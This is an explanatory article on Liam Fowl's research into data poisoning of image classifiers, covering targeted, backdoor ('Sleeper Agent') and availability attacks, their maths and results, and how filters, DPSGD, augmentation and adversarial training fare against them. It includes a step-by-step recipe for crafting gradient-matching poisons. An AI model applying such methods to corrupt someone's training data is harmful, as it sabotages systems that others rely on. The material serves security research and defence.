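# Liam Fowl's research on data poisoning and the security of trained models

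## Fowl's work and the three kinds of data poisoning

Liam Fowl is a mathematician who works on machine learning. Between 2020 and 2022 he co-wrote papers on data poisoning, which means altering a model's training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. The models in these papers are image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. A targeted attack makes the classifier mislabel one picture that the attacker chose beforehand. A backdoor attack makes it mislabel pictures that contain a certain pattern, called the trigger. An availability attack makes it perform badly in general. Fowl and his co-authors made targeted and backdoor attacks work by changing 1% of the training data or less, but their availability attacks required changing all or nearly all of it.

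### Career and papers

According to his curriculum vitae, Fowl earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics at the University of Maryland, College Park, in 2016 and stayed on for a doctorate, which he finished in May 2022. His advisers were Wojciech Czaja, a mathematician, and Tom Goldstein, a computer scientist. He had moved to Google by November 2022 and was still there in January 2025. He co-authored a paper in each of those months, neither of them about security. *Exploring Sequence-to-Sequence Transformer-Transducer Models for Keyword Spotting* (Labrador, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) is about detecting phrases like "Okay Google" in speech. *3D Gaussian Splatting with Normal Information for Mesh Extraction and Improved Rendering* (Krishnan, Fowl and Duraiswami, 2025) describes a method for reconstructing surfaces in three-dimensional scenes.

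The poisoning papers are team work, and Fowl often shared first authorship. The main ones are:

- *MetaPoison* (2020), a targeted attack. W. Ronny Huang and Jonas Geiping were joint first authors and Fowl came third.
- *Witches' Brew*, also a targeted attack, in which Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) reached much larger datasets. Geiping and Fowl were joint first authors.
- *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* (a 2020 workshop paper) and *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), both on availability attacks. Fowl is the first-named of several equal first authors on each.
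- *Sleeper Agent*, a backdoor attack by Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021). Hossein Souri and Fowl were joint first authors.

Pedro Sandoval Segura led a shorter paper in 2022, *Poisons That Are Learned Faster Are More Effective*. The latest poisoning paper on Fowl's page in ML Anthology, an index of conference papers, is a 2024 workshop paper on making poisons with an image-generation technique, with Souri as first author. Fowl also co-wrote several papers on defences. In separate work on federated learning, in which users' devices send a server model updates instead of their data, he and his colleagues showed that a malicious server can recover private data from the updates.

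In his dissertation, *Analysis of Data Security Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning* (2022), Fowl describes his contributions to two of the poisoning papers. For *Witches' Brew*, he jointly conceived the central mechanism, ran a substantial part of the large experiments and helped formulate the theoretical result. For *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, he jointly conceived the stronger of the attack's two versions, ran most of the experiments and wrote most of the text.

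### The concern with unchecked data

These papers are motivated by the worry that people train models on data nobody has checked. Fowl points out in his dissertation's introduction that vision models often train on millions of images and language models on hundreds of millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and that this data is "often not curated". Geiping and colleagues explain that an outsider's files can enter a training set when developers scrape images from the web, collect data from a website's users, or download academic datasets that somebody else scraped from social media. Souri and colleagues add that data collection is increasingly automated.

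Fowl concludes that training data should be "under the same scrutiny as the model itself". He argues that human reviewers will not catch poisoned pictures, because they look normal and carry the right labels. He also treats poisoning as a way to protect data. In his work on availability attacks, the "attacker" may be a social media company that alters its users' photographs before publishing them, so that a scraper cannot train a useful model on them.

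The evidence for all this comes from experiments in which the researchers both poisoned a dataset and trained the victim's model on it. The results show what an attacker could do, but not how often anyone does it. Fowl's views on record are those in his technical writing. The bibliography page *Liam Fowl* lists at least 29 papers from 2019 to 2025, and none of their titles concerns AI alignment.

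### Training, testing and small changes

The classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training starts from random parameters. The network labels a small batch of training images, and a loss function turns its errors into a single number, the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The training program then computes the gradient, the direction in which a change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. This procedure, called stochastic gradient descent, runs through the whole dataset many times. Every image contributes to some of the steps, so anyone who can alter images can influence the final parameters.

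Afterwards the developer measures accuracy, the share of correct labels on images that the network did not train on. This research repeatedly uses two public datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as dog, frog and truck. ImageNet has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, usually cropped to 224 by 224 pixels. Experiments on CIFAR-10 need little computation, but ImageNet is closer to what a company would use. Attacks that work on CIFAR-10 can require far too much computation on ImageNet.

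Poisoning research borrowed one of its tools from the study of adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that an already trained model misclassifies it. For example, a photograph still looks like a dog to a person, but the network labels it "cat". The usual method adjusts the pixels, rather than the network's parameters, in repeated small steps that raise the network's loss. After each step, it brings the image back within a perturbation bound, ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change on the scale from 0 to 255. With ε = 8, a pixel that starts at 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Most of the experiments in Fowl's papers use a bound of 8 or 16.

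Data poisoning attacks a model during training, while adversarial examples attack it at test time, when it is already in use. Fowl notes that researchers generally consider poisoning harder, because the poisoner does not know how the victim (the person or company training the model) will train it or what parameters will result. Poisoned images whose changes stay within a small bound are normally clean-label, meaning they still carry the label a human would give them.

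### Three attacks on a luggage scanner

Geiping and colleagues illustrate the targeted attack with a security scanner that classifies pictures of luggage. An attacker wants the scanner to pass one bag as safe and can alter a small part of the training set, usually less than 1%. A human checks the whole set, notices nothing wrong and gives every picture its correct label. A company then trains the scanner on the set, tests it as usual and installs it. The scanner works properly on other luggage but passes the attacker's bag as safe.

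This attacker changes neither the bag nor its picture at test time, but must choose the target in advance. The attack is also aimed at an image, not an object, so someone who tried it on a real scanner would first need a picture similar to the one the scanner will take. Ordinary accuracy tests do not expose the attack, because a single wrong answer on a picture outside the test set does not affect the score.

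An attacker who does not know in advance which bag will need to get through can use a backdoor attack, which makes the scanner pass a dangerous bag as safe if it carries a trigger, such as a small coloured sticker. Besides altering part of the training data, the attacker must later put the sticker on the bag. Accuracy tests don't reveal this attack either, because the test pictures have no stickers. In Souri and colleagues' experiments, clean networks classified 92.31% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and backdoored networks 92.16%. Their trigger was also absent from the training pictures, so searching those pictures for it would have found nothing.

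An availability attacker wants the scanner to perform poorly on bags in general, and doesn't need to alter anything at test time. An ordinary accuracy test shows the damage if the company has clean pictures to test on, but a test set drawn from the same poisoned collection could hide it.

The availability attack also needs far more poisoned data. Early versions, against much simpler models, changed only a small portion of the training set, but in the recent work on deep networks the poisoner typically alters every image. When Fowl and his co-authors poisoned only part of the data, the resulting models did about as well as if the victim had found and removed the poisoned images, because the clean images were enough to train on. An outsider who slips a few pictures into a large scraped collection therefore can't use the availability attack, but can still use the other two. Souri and colleagues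 call control of the entire training set an unrealistic assumption in many settings, although it is a natural one for a company that poisons its own photographs before release.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the field in nearly the same way. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning, and adds model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the parameters directly. Vassilev and colleagues class targeted and backdoor attacks as violations of integrity, in which the system still runs but gives some answers that the attacker chose. They also agree on the practical differences. Backdoor attacks are the only ones in their survey that require control of both training and test data, and standard performance measures usually reveal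 availability attacks. They note that, with one exception, researchers had tried the main targeted attacks only on images.

### One problem with three goals

All three attacks have the same mathematical form. The attacker chooses changes to the data, the victim trains on the result, and the attacker's success depends on the trained model:

$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal{C}}\; A\big(\theta(\Delta)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta=\theta(\Delta)\ \text{minimises}\ \frac{\ell_1+\ell_2+\dots+\ell_N}{N}\quad\text{and}\quad \ell_i=\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

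The part after "where" describes the victim's ordinary training. There are $N$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and $\Delta_i$ is what the attacker adds to image $i$. $F$ is the network, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss function, and $\ell_i$ is the loss on image $i$. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimize the average loss, and $\theta(\Delta)$ is the result. On the left, the attacker chooses the changes $\Delta$ to minimize a different quantity, $A$. The set $\mathcal{C}$ limits these changes. No pixel may change by more than ε, and $\Delta_i$ must be zero for every image outside the poison budget, which is the share of the training data that the attacker may alter. The labels $y_i$ stay the same.

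Only $A$ and the budget differ from one attack to another:

- For a targeted attack, $A$ is the loss on the chosen image $x^t$ when the attacker's preferred label counts as correct, $\mathcal{L}(F(x^t,\theta),y^{\text{adv}})$. It is small when the scanner confidently calls the dangerous bag safe.
- For a backdoor attack, $A$ is the average of $\mathcal{L}(F(x+p,\theta),y^{\text{adv}})$ over many images $x$ of one class, where $p$ is the trigger.
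- For an availability attack, $A$ is the average loss on ordinary images with their true labels, with a minus sign in front, so that the attacker gains as the errors grow.

Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem, because one optimisation sits inside another. For simple models such as support vector machines and logistic regression, researchers have tackled it directly, since training has a single best solution and they can work out how it shifts when the data changes. Deep networks don't allow this shortcut. To improve the poison, the attacker needs to know how a slight change to one pixel would affect $A$. The pixel affects $A$ only through the finished parameters, so the attacker has to calculate backwards through every training update. In the experiments in Fowl's dissertation, one ImageNet training run passes 40 times through more than a million images in batches of 128, which takes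 over 300,000 updates. Working back through them all would give only one small adjustment to the poison, and an attack needs many. *Witches' Brew* uses 250, each requiring much less computation.

The other difficulty, which more computing power would not remove, is that the attacker does not know the victim's random starting parameters, the order in which the images will come up, or the random crops and flips that developers routinely apply to them. The victim might end up with any of a range of models, so the attacker has no single $\theta(\Delta)$ to aim at. Attackers of deep networks therefore have to use approximations, and Fowl spent much of his work on poisoning looking for ones that need little enough computation to run on ImageNet and still succeed when the victim trains from a fresh random start.

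## How each attack works and how much data it needs

Fowl and his co-authors tested targeted and backdoor attacks on image classifiers between 2020 and 2022. These attacks use gradient matching, an approximation based on single training steps instead of a whole training run. The researchers' best availability attack uses a simpler method.

### The targeted attack

In one of Geiping and colleagues' test cases, the attacker wants a network trained on ImageNet to label a particular photograph of an otter "Labrador retriever". The researchers alter real Labrador photographs so that training on them moves the network's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the otter photograph with the wrong label would. Adding the mislabelled otter itself to the training set would be the crudest way to move the parameters towards the wrong answer, but a reviewer would spot an otter among the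 Labradors.

The method compares two gradients, both taken with respect to the parameters $\theta$:

$$g^{\text{adv}}=\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta),y^{\text{adv}}\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad g^{\text{poison}}=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big)$$

The first is the attacker's gradient, which comes from the otter $x^t$ with the wrong label $y^{\text{adv}}$. The second comes from the $P$ poisoned Labradors with their correct labels. The attacker adjusts the changes $\Delta$ to minimize the matching loss:

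$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{g^{\text{adv}}\cdot g^{\text{poison}}}{\lVert g^{\text{adv}}\rVert\,\lVert g^{\text{poison}}\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. The lengths of the gradients cancel out, which helps because they vary enormously during training. When Geiping and colleagues tried to match the lengths as well, success on CIFAR-10 fell from 91% to 61%.

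For example, in a network with only two parameters, the attacker's gradient might be (3, 4) and the poison gradient (5, 0). Both have length 5 and their dot product is 15, so their cosine similarity is 15/25 = 0.6 and the matching loss is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the victim's step against the poison gradient changes the parameters by (−0.5, 0). This lowers the attacker's loss by about 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, even though the victim is only training to recognize Labradors. If the poison gradient were (3, 4), a perfect match, a step with the same learning rate would lower the attacker's loss by about 2.5.

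Geiping and colleagues prove that the effect lasts through training if the victim's steps are small enough and the cosine stays above some fixed positive number. Each step then lowers the attacker's loss until that loss levels off. The condition on the cosine is hard to meet because the attacker optimizes the match at only one setting of the parameters, and the victim's training passes through many others. In a test on ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, the cosine stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, but it turned negative after an early phase when the training data was clean.

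To make the poison, the attacker goes through these steps:

1. Train a network on clean data, or download one, and freeze its parameters.
2. Choose the images to poison from the class whose label the target should receive.
3. Add random changes to them, within the perturbation bound.
4. Crop, shift and flip the images at random, calculate the matching loss, and adjust the pixels to lower it. Trim any change that exceeds the bound. Do this 250 times.
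5. Start again from new random changes, eight times in all, and keep the version with the lowest matching loss.

The attacker uses random crops and flips when making the poisons, to imitate the victim's own. On CIFAR-10, poisons made without them succeeded every time against victims who did not crop or flip, but only 32.5% of the time against victims who did. Making the poisons with crops and flips raised the success rate against those victims to 91.25%.

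The method's predecessor, *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020), simulated the victim's training more directly. For each adjustment to the poison, it trained a network two steps ahead on the poisoned data and calculated backwards through both steps. Poisons made on a single network worked on that network but not on new ones, so *MetaPoison* used 24 networks at different stages of training and regularly restarted them from new random parameters. This required nearly 9,000 passes through the training data, by Geiping and colleagues' count. Gradient matching needs only one trained network, and its calculations involve only the poisoned images. Geiping and colleagues poisoned ImageNet with it in under four processor-hours, and they estimate that *MetaPoison* would take over 500 days on one graphics processor.

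Two observations suggest why poison made on one network can work on another. If the attacker could change the Labradors without limit, the best poison would be a copy of the otter, and its gradient would match the attacker's in every network. Changes within a small bound achieve only part of this match, but they presumably benefit from the same effect. Geiping and colleagues also cite earlier research in which gradients that aligned in one network often aligned in others, even those of a different design.

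The CIFAR-10 tests used ten random combinations of target and poison class, with eight new networks trained on each poisoned dataset. With 1% of the training images (500) poisoned and ε = 16, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on ResNet-18. MetaPoison succeeded 42.5% of the time, but it had been tuned for a smaller bound combined with a slight change of colour. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 80% of the time with only 0.05% of the images (about 640) poisoned and ε = 8. This figure is less certain because the ImageNet tests trained only one network for each of ten combinations.

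The attack can still work when a victim scrapes only some of the poisoned images. When Geiping and colleagues randomly discarded half of the victim's ImageNet data, both poisoned and clean, all five attempts still succeeded. When they discarded 70%, three of five succeeded.

Results were weaker on the shared benchmark in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) built it because researchers had tested earlier attacks under conditions that were too different to compare and often too favourable. One attack's success rate dropped from 88% to 19% once the victim cropped and flipped the training images. The benchmark allows a 1% budget and ε = 8 on CIFAR-10 and averages 100 trials. Gradient matching, with poison made on a single ResNet-18, succeeded in 45% of trials against other ResNet-18 networks, 36% against MobileNet-V2, and 8% against VGG11, an older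 design. The four earlier attacks on the benchmark never exceeded 4%. When Geiping and colleagues made the poison on six networks, two of each design, success on VGG11 rose to 35%, so an attacker who can't guess the victim's design can compensate by preparing for several.

They also tested the attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model on uploaded data without disclosing how. They poisoned 0.1% of ImageNet for one target, with a much looser bound of ε = 32. The attacker's label was the model's top prediction in one of five runs and among its top five in all of them.

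Schwarzschild and colleagues warn against comparing attacks only by the percentage of training data they poison, because the same percentage can produce very different success rates on datasets of different sizes. Knowing the number of poisoned images also helps.

### The backdoor attack

In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri and colleagues keep the matching loss but replace the attacker's gradient, so that the poison works for any picture of a chosen class that carries the trigger. Suppose the attacker wants the network to label dogs as cats whenever a small coloured patch appears. The attacker pastes the patch onto many dog pictures and computes the average gradient that would make a network label them "cat". The attacker then alters ordinary cat pictures until their gradient points the same way, and publishes only these cat pictures, so the patch never enters the training data. The patch covers 8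 by 8 pixels on CIFAR-10, about 6% of the picture, and 30 by 30 pixels on ImageNet, under 2%.

Gradient matching alone made a weak backdoor, so Souri and colleagues added two techniques. They poisoned the images with the largest gradients, since these influence training most, and they retrained the attacker's network on the poisoned data several times while making the poison. Without this retraining, the attacker would tune the poison to a network trained only on clean data, unlike the victim's network.

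They measured what each technique contributes on CIFAR-10, with a 1% budget and ε = 16:

| Version of the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Patch always in the bottom right corner | 19% |
| Patch in random positions | 34% |
| Random positions and retraining | 59% |
| Random positions and high-gradient images | 63% |
| Random positions, retraining and high-gradient images | 85% |

The two techniques thus account for the rise from 34% to 85%, and the rest of the gain comes from varying the patch's position.

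The success rate is the share of patched test images that the model gives the attacker's label. It rose from 25% with 50 poisoned images (0.1% of CIFAR-10) to 50% with 100, 72% with 250 and 85% with 500 (1%). Making the changes less visible, with ε = 8 instead of 16, reduced the success rate of the 1% attack to 37%. On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the training images gave a success rate of 44%, compared with the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes.

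Poisons made on one ResNet-18 worked about 30% of the time on networks of other designs. As with the targeted attack, using several networks helped, and poisons made on a mixture of designs that excluded the victim's worked between 42% and 63% of the time. Souri and colleagues caution that nearly every patched picture fools the network with some pairs of classes, but few do with others. This is partly because a large object can dominate a picture even with the patch on it.

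### The availability attack

An attacker can't destroy a network's overall accuracy by combining targeted attacks. When Geiping and colleagues targeted 16 CIFAR-10 images at once with a 4% poisoning budget, they succeeded on only 18% of them. In *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) explain that a targeted attack changes the boundary between two classes around one image, which does not work for images in general. They therefore altered every training image so that the training gradient matched the gradient of a loss that favours wrong answers on the whole clean dataset. With ε = 8, this cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 65.70% to 37.58%.

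A simpler attack then did much better. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, drop gradient matching and solve an ordinary one-level problem:

$$\max_{\Delta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta^*),\,y_i\big)\quad\text{with no pixel changed by more than }\varepsilon$$

Here $\theta^*$ are the fixed parameters of a network already trained on clean data. The attack applies the standard recipe for adversarial examples to all $N$ training images, which keep their true labels. The poisoner can alter each image separately, so a company could alter photographs as users upload them. In a second version, the poisoner pushes all images of one class towards another fixed class, such as every dog towards "cat".

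On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, the first version reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.56% to 6.25%. The poisoner did not need to know the victim's network design or training settings, and four other designs ended up between 6% and 11%. Random guessing would give 10%, so the networks had learned something systematically wrong. Changing a picture of a dog so that a network classifies it as a cat adds patterns that networks associate with cats. A new network trained on such pictures under the label "dog" learns that these patterns mean "dog", and it then labels ordinary cats as dogs. The victim sees no sign of trouble during training because the network labels 99.99% of the poisoned training images correctly, though it labels only 6.16% of the same images correctly without the changes.

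Fowl and colleagues checked this explanation by giving the poisoned images the labels that the poisoner's network assigned, so that a dog altered to look like a cat was labelled a cat. Accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, which means that the altered images contain plenty of useful information under the wrong labels. A victim cannot use this as a remedy because it requires the poisoner's network, or the clean data to train an equivalent one.

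On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the first version lowered accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, and the second lowered it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that the first version pushes images into only a few classes, so the added patterns don't help the network tell classes apart, and it doesn't use them.

All of these figures depend on poisoning the entire dataset. Fowl and colleagues also mixed poisoned and clean images, and compared the result with training on the clean part alone:

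| Clean share of CIFAR-10 | Clean part alone | Clean and poisoned together |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% |

With 5,000 clean images among 45,000 poisoned ones, accuracy recovers from about 6% to 85%. Poisoning a fifth of the dataset, a far larger share than the other attacks need, would lower accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with fully clean data.

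The mixing results are good for a company protecting its released data from scrapers, which is the use Fowl and colleagues had in mind, because the scraper gains almost nothing from the protected images. The method can even protect a few people within a large collection if it alters all of their pictures. In a face recognition test with over 10,000 people, Fowl and colleagues poisoned the training photographs of only 50. The system's accuracy on those 50 people fell from 86% to 8%.

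Newer methods have not removed the limit for images. In *When Priors Backfire* (2026), a protective poison covering 10% to 30% of the data lowers accuracy only slightly below that of a model trained on the clean part alone. *Train in Vain* (2026) reports protection with 10% of a dataset poisoned, but the data is computer code, and the paper judges protection by whether fine-tuning on the data still brings a meaningful gain.

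Even with every image poisoned, the damage depends on when the victim stops training. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) recreated the second version of the attack on CIFAR-10 and tracked accuracy over 100 passes through the data. Accuracy peaked at 57.30% around the eighth pass and ended at 8.15%. A victim with some clean test images could identify the peak and keep the network from that point, which would be poor but not useless. Among the 25 poisons they compared, those that networks learned fastest tended to produce the lowest peak accuracy. The lowest peak, 24.51%, came from a simple pattern of four coloured blocks, identical for every image in a class.

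The main results for the three attacks, all on ResNet-18 networks, are:

| Attack | Goal | Budget | Result | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | One chosen image gets the attacker's label | 1% of CIFAR-10; 0.05% of ImageNet | 90% success; 80% success | The target image, and a trained network similar to the victim's |
| Backdoor | Images of one class get the attacker's label when they carry the trigger | 1% of CIFAR-10; 0.05% of ImageNet | 85% success; 44% success | A similar network, and enough data to retrain it; must also be able to put the trigger on test inputs |
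| Availability | Low accuracy in general | All of CIFAR-10; all of ImageNet | Accuracy falls from 94.56% to 6.25%; from 66.56% to 1.45% | A network trained on clean data of the same kind, but not the victim's design |

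## How defences fared against these attacks

Few of the defences that researchers tried against Fowl's attacks stopped them without making the model much less accurate. Some of those tried remove suspicious images, and others change how the network trains. Some of the evidence comes from Fowl's own papers on defences, and some comes from his attack papers, which test methods that other people had proposed.

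Most of the tests below used ResNet-18 networks and CIFAR-10. For targeted and backdoor attacks, the attacker usually poisoned 1% of the images with ε = 16. Without a defence, *Witches' Brew* then succeeded 90% of the time and *Sleeper Agent* 85%, and the networks' accuracy was about 92%. The availability attack poisoned every image with ε = 8 and lowered accuracy from 94.56% to about 7%.

### Filtering out suspicious images

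Most filters use an image's features, the numbers that a network's second-to-last layer computes from it. Images of the same class usually have similar features, so a filter can look for images whose features are unusual for their class.

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, including Fowl, 2019) describes a filter that compares each training image with the k images whose features are closest to its own. It discards the image if its label differs from the most common label among these neighbours. The method relies on poisoned images having features close to those of the target's class, as they do in an earlier targeted attack called feature collision. That attack alters pictures of frogs, for example, until their features nearly match those of one chosen airplane. Most of the altered frogs' neighbours are then real airplanes, provided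 that k is more than twice the number of poisoned images, so the filter discards the frogs. In tests on a modified version of AlexNet, an older network design, the filter with k = 5,000 removed 799 of 800 poisoned images and only 0.6% of the clean ones, and every attack failed.

These tests covered only fine-tuning, in which the victim takes a network already trained on clean data and trains it a little further. The filter can fail even there. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which presents a stronger attack of the same family, reports that poisoned images usually passed the filter when they outnumbered the images of the target's true class. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues also tested filters against this attack during fine-tuning. The attack still succeeded 75% of the time against Deep k-NN, but two other filters stopped it completely and lowered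 accuracy by less than one point.

Gradient matching does not need to move the poisoned images' features towards the target's. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues found that the features of poisoned images were spread out much like those of clean ones. They poisoned 2,000 of the 5,000 images in one CIFAR-10 class, or 4% of the whole dataset, and used an outlier filter to remove 500 images. On average, 248 of the removed images were poisoned, slightly more than the 200 or so expected if 500 images from that class were removed at random. Over 1,700 poisoned images remained, and the attack needs only 500 to succeed 90% of the time.

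In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) tested other filters against the 1% version of the attack. The attack still succeeded 90% of the time after deep k-NN and 95% of the time after spectral signatures, which removes the images that stand out most along the main direction in which the features vary. Activation clustering, which sorts features into groups and looks for a suspicious one, reduced the success rate to 30%.

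Souri and colleagues found that *Sleeper Agent* still succeeded 37% of the time against spectral signatures, with the network's accuracy at 90%. Activation clustering reduced the attack's success rate to 15%, but accuracy fell to 72%. Methods that inspect or repair the finished network did no better. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the network, never identified the backdoored class, although it was designed for more conventional backdoors. Pruning suspicious neurons reduced the attack's success rate to 28% and accuracy to 72%.

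Filters are also weak against an attacker who knows about them. Geiping and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper that such an attacker can make poisoned images that score low on whatever measure of oddness the filter uses.

### Limiting each image's influence

During training, DPSGD clips the gradients so that no image can pull the parameters very far, and then adds random noise. This should keep any small group of images, including poisoned ones, from changing the model much.

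Earlier work by Ma, Zhu and Hsu, which Borgnia and colleagues restate, turns this idea into a guarantee. Let ρ measure how much one training image can affect the probability of ending up with any particular model, with smaller values meaning less effect. Let $J$ be the attacker's expected loss, which is never negative and which the attacker wants to reduce. If the attacker changes $m$ images, then in the simplest case

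$$J_{\text{poisoned}}\;\ge\;e^{-\rho m}\,J_{\text{clean}}$$

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisoned images grows. With ρ = 0.01, 50 poisoned images can reduce the attacker's loss by at most 39%, but 500 could reduce it by over 99%. Borgnia and colleagues note that the protection is usually better in practice, because the formula covers the worst case.

Defences that weakened these attacks also made the models much less accurate. Geiping and colleagues had to give up more than 20 points of accuracy to push the success rate of *Witches' Brew* below 15%. Souri and colleagues reduced *Sleeper Agent*'s success rate to 13%, but accuracy fell to 70%. Noise that hides the effect of a poisoned image also limits what the network can learn from clean ones.

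DPSGD helps even less against an availability attack, because there is no small group of poisoned images to suppress. When Fowl and colleagues used it to train on fully poisoned data, accuracy reached only 25%.

### Altering the data during training

Most developers already crop and flip training images at random, and some stronger kinds of augmentation combine images. In mixup, the network trains on the average of two images, such as a dog and a truck, with a label that is half "dog" and half "truck". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and splits the label in proportion to the area each image covers. Cutout blanks out a rectangle. MaxUp prepares several altered versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. Mixing should dilute a poisoned image, as long as the other image is probably clean.

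Fowl and his co-authors tested these methods against *Witches' Brew*. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, considered both an attacker who does not know about the defence and one who adapts to it. The adaptive attacker trains a network with the same augmentation before making the poison. Each success rate is an average over 20 runs, so small differences mean little:

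| Defence | Success, attacker unaware | Success, attacker adapts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.64% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |
| DPSGD, stronger noise | 1% | 40% | 81.62% |

With the methods that kept accuracy close to 92%, the adaptive attacker still succeeded at least 60% of the time. Only MaxUp reduced the attacker's success rate to 20%, but it also lowered accuracy by six points. Defending against this attack therefore did involve a trade-off between security and accuracy, though a milder one than with DPSGD.

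The paper's title fits its backdoor results better. In that experiment, the attacker pasted a visible 4-by-4-pixel patch onto every training image of one class. CutMix reduced the attack's success from 100% to 36% and raised accuracy from 85% to 94%, because the network could no longer rely on the patch to recognise the class. Mixup had no effect. When the attacker patched only a tenth of the class, or 1% of the dataset, CutMix reduced success from 57% to 23% and mixup reduced it to 42%.

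Souri and colleagues found that *Sleeper Agent* still succeeded 70% of the time under mixup, with the model at 91% accuracy, which seems to contradict these findings. The poisoning budget was 1% in both papers, so the difference lies in the attack and the augmentation. Mixup had also been weak against backdoors in the earlier paper. The large improvement there came from CutMix, which cuts up or covers a visible patch, and *Sleeper Agent*'s training images contain no patch. Souri and colleagues report no results for CutMix, four-image mixup or MaxUp, so it is unclear whether these would stop the attack.

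In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia and colleagues tested an older backdoor attack with a hidden trigger. Mixup reduced the attack's success rate from 60% to 20%, and CutMix reduced it to 10%. But the attack works only when the victim fine-tunes a fixed network that the attacker knows.

*DP-InstaHide* also combines mixup with random noise and proves a guarantee of the same kind as DPSGD's. In an average of k images, each contributes only 1/k of the result, so less noise is enough to hide it. For images rescaled so that no two differ by more than 1 in total, the proof gives

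$$\rho\;\le\;\frac{T}{k\,\sigma}$$

where $T$ is the number of mixed images and $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise. By this bound, mixing four images protects at least four times as well as adding the same noise to single images. In the experiments, MaxUp with enough added noise stopped even the adaptive version of *Witches' Brew*. On ImageNet, without noise, four-image mixup reduced the attack's success from 90% to 30% in ten trials.

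Mixing pairs of training images does little against availability attacks, because both images are poisoned. Fowl and colleagues measured 16% accuracy with mixup, 10% with CutMix, and 12% when they blurred the images.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the victim turns each batch of images into adversarial examples by altering them to raise the network's loss, then trains on them with their correct labels. The network learns to ignore small changes to its input, so this should help as long as the poison also consists of small changes.

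Adversarial training was the only defence that worked well against the availability attack, restoring accuracy to 83%. That is still more than 11 points below normal, and about what a network achieves with normal training on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10. Adversarial training lowers accuracy more on larger datasets. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy dropped from 76% to 48% with adversarial training, even though its training data was clean. Against *Sleeper Agent*, a mild form of adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate only to 53%, with model accuracy at 89%.

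In their 2021 paper, Geiping and colleagues adapted the method to poisoning. During training, the victim plays the part of the attacker:

1. Split each batch at random into images to poison and stand-in targets.
2. Choose a wrong label for the targets.
3. Use a few steps of gradient matching to alter the first group, so that training on it would push the network towards the wrong label.
4. Train on both groups with their correct labels.

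The victim has an advantage because it can make its poison on the network it is training, whereas a real attacker has to use a substitute. *Witches' Brew* failed in all 20 trials, even though the attacker had trained a substitute network with the same defence. The defence lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3% and increased training time from 16 minutes to over four hours. It also worked against attacks not used in training, for example cutting *MetaPoison*'s success from 70% to 10%.

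This success depends on every pixel changing only slightly. A visible patch changes a few pixels a great deal, and the victim would have to guess what it looks like. Geiping and colleagues put patches on 5% of the training images and had the victim search for the most harmful patch at each step. This took six hours and reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 63% for a checkerboard patch and not at all for a Firefox logo. Pasting in random pieces of other training images, which is the same as CutMix, reduced the rate to 26% for both patches and took no extra time.

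### Attacks that fail under ordinary training

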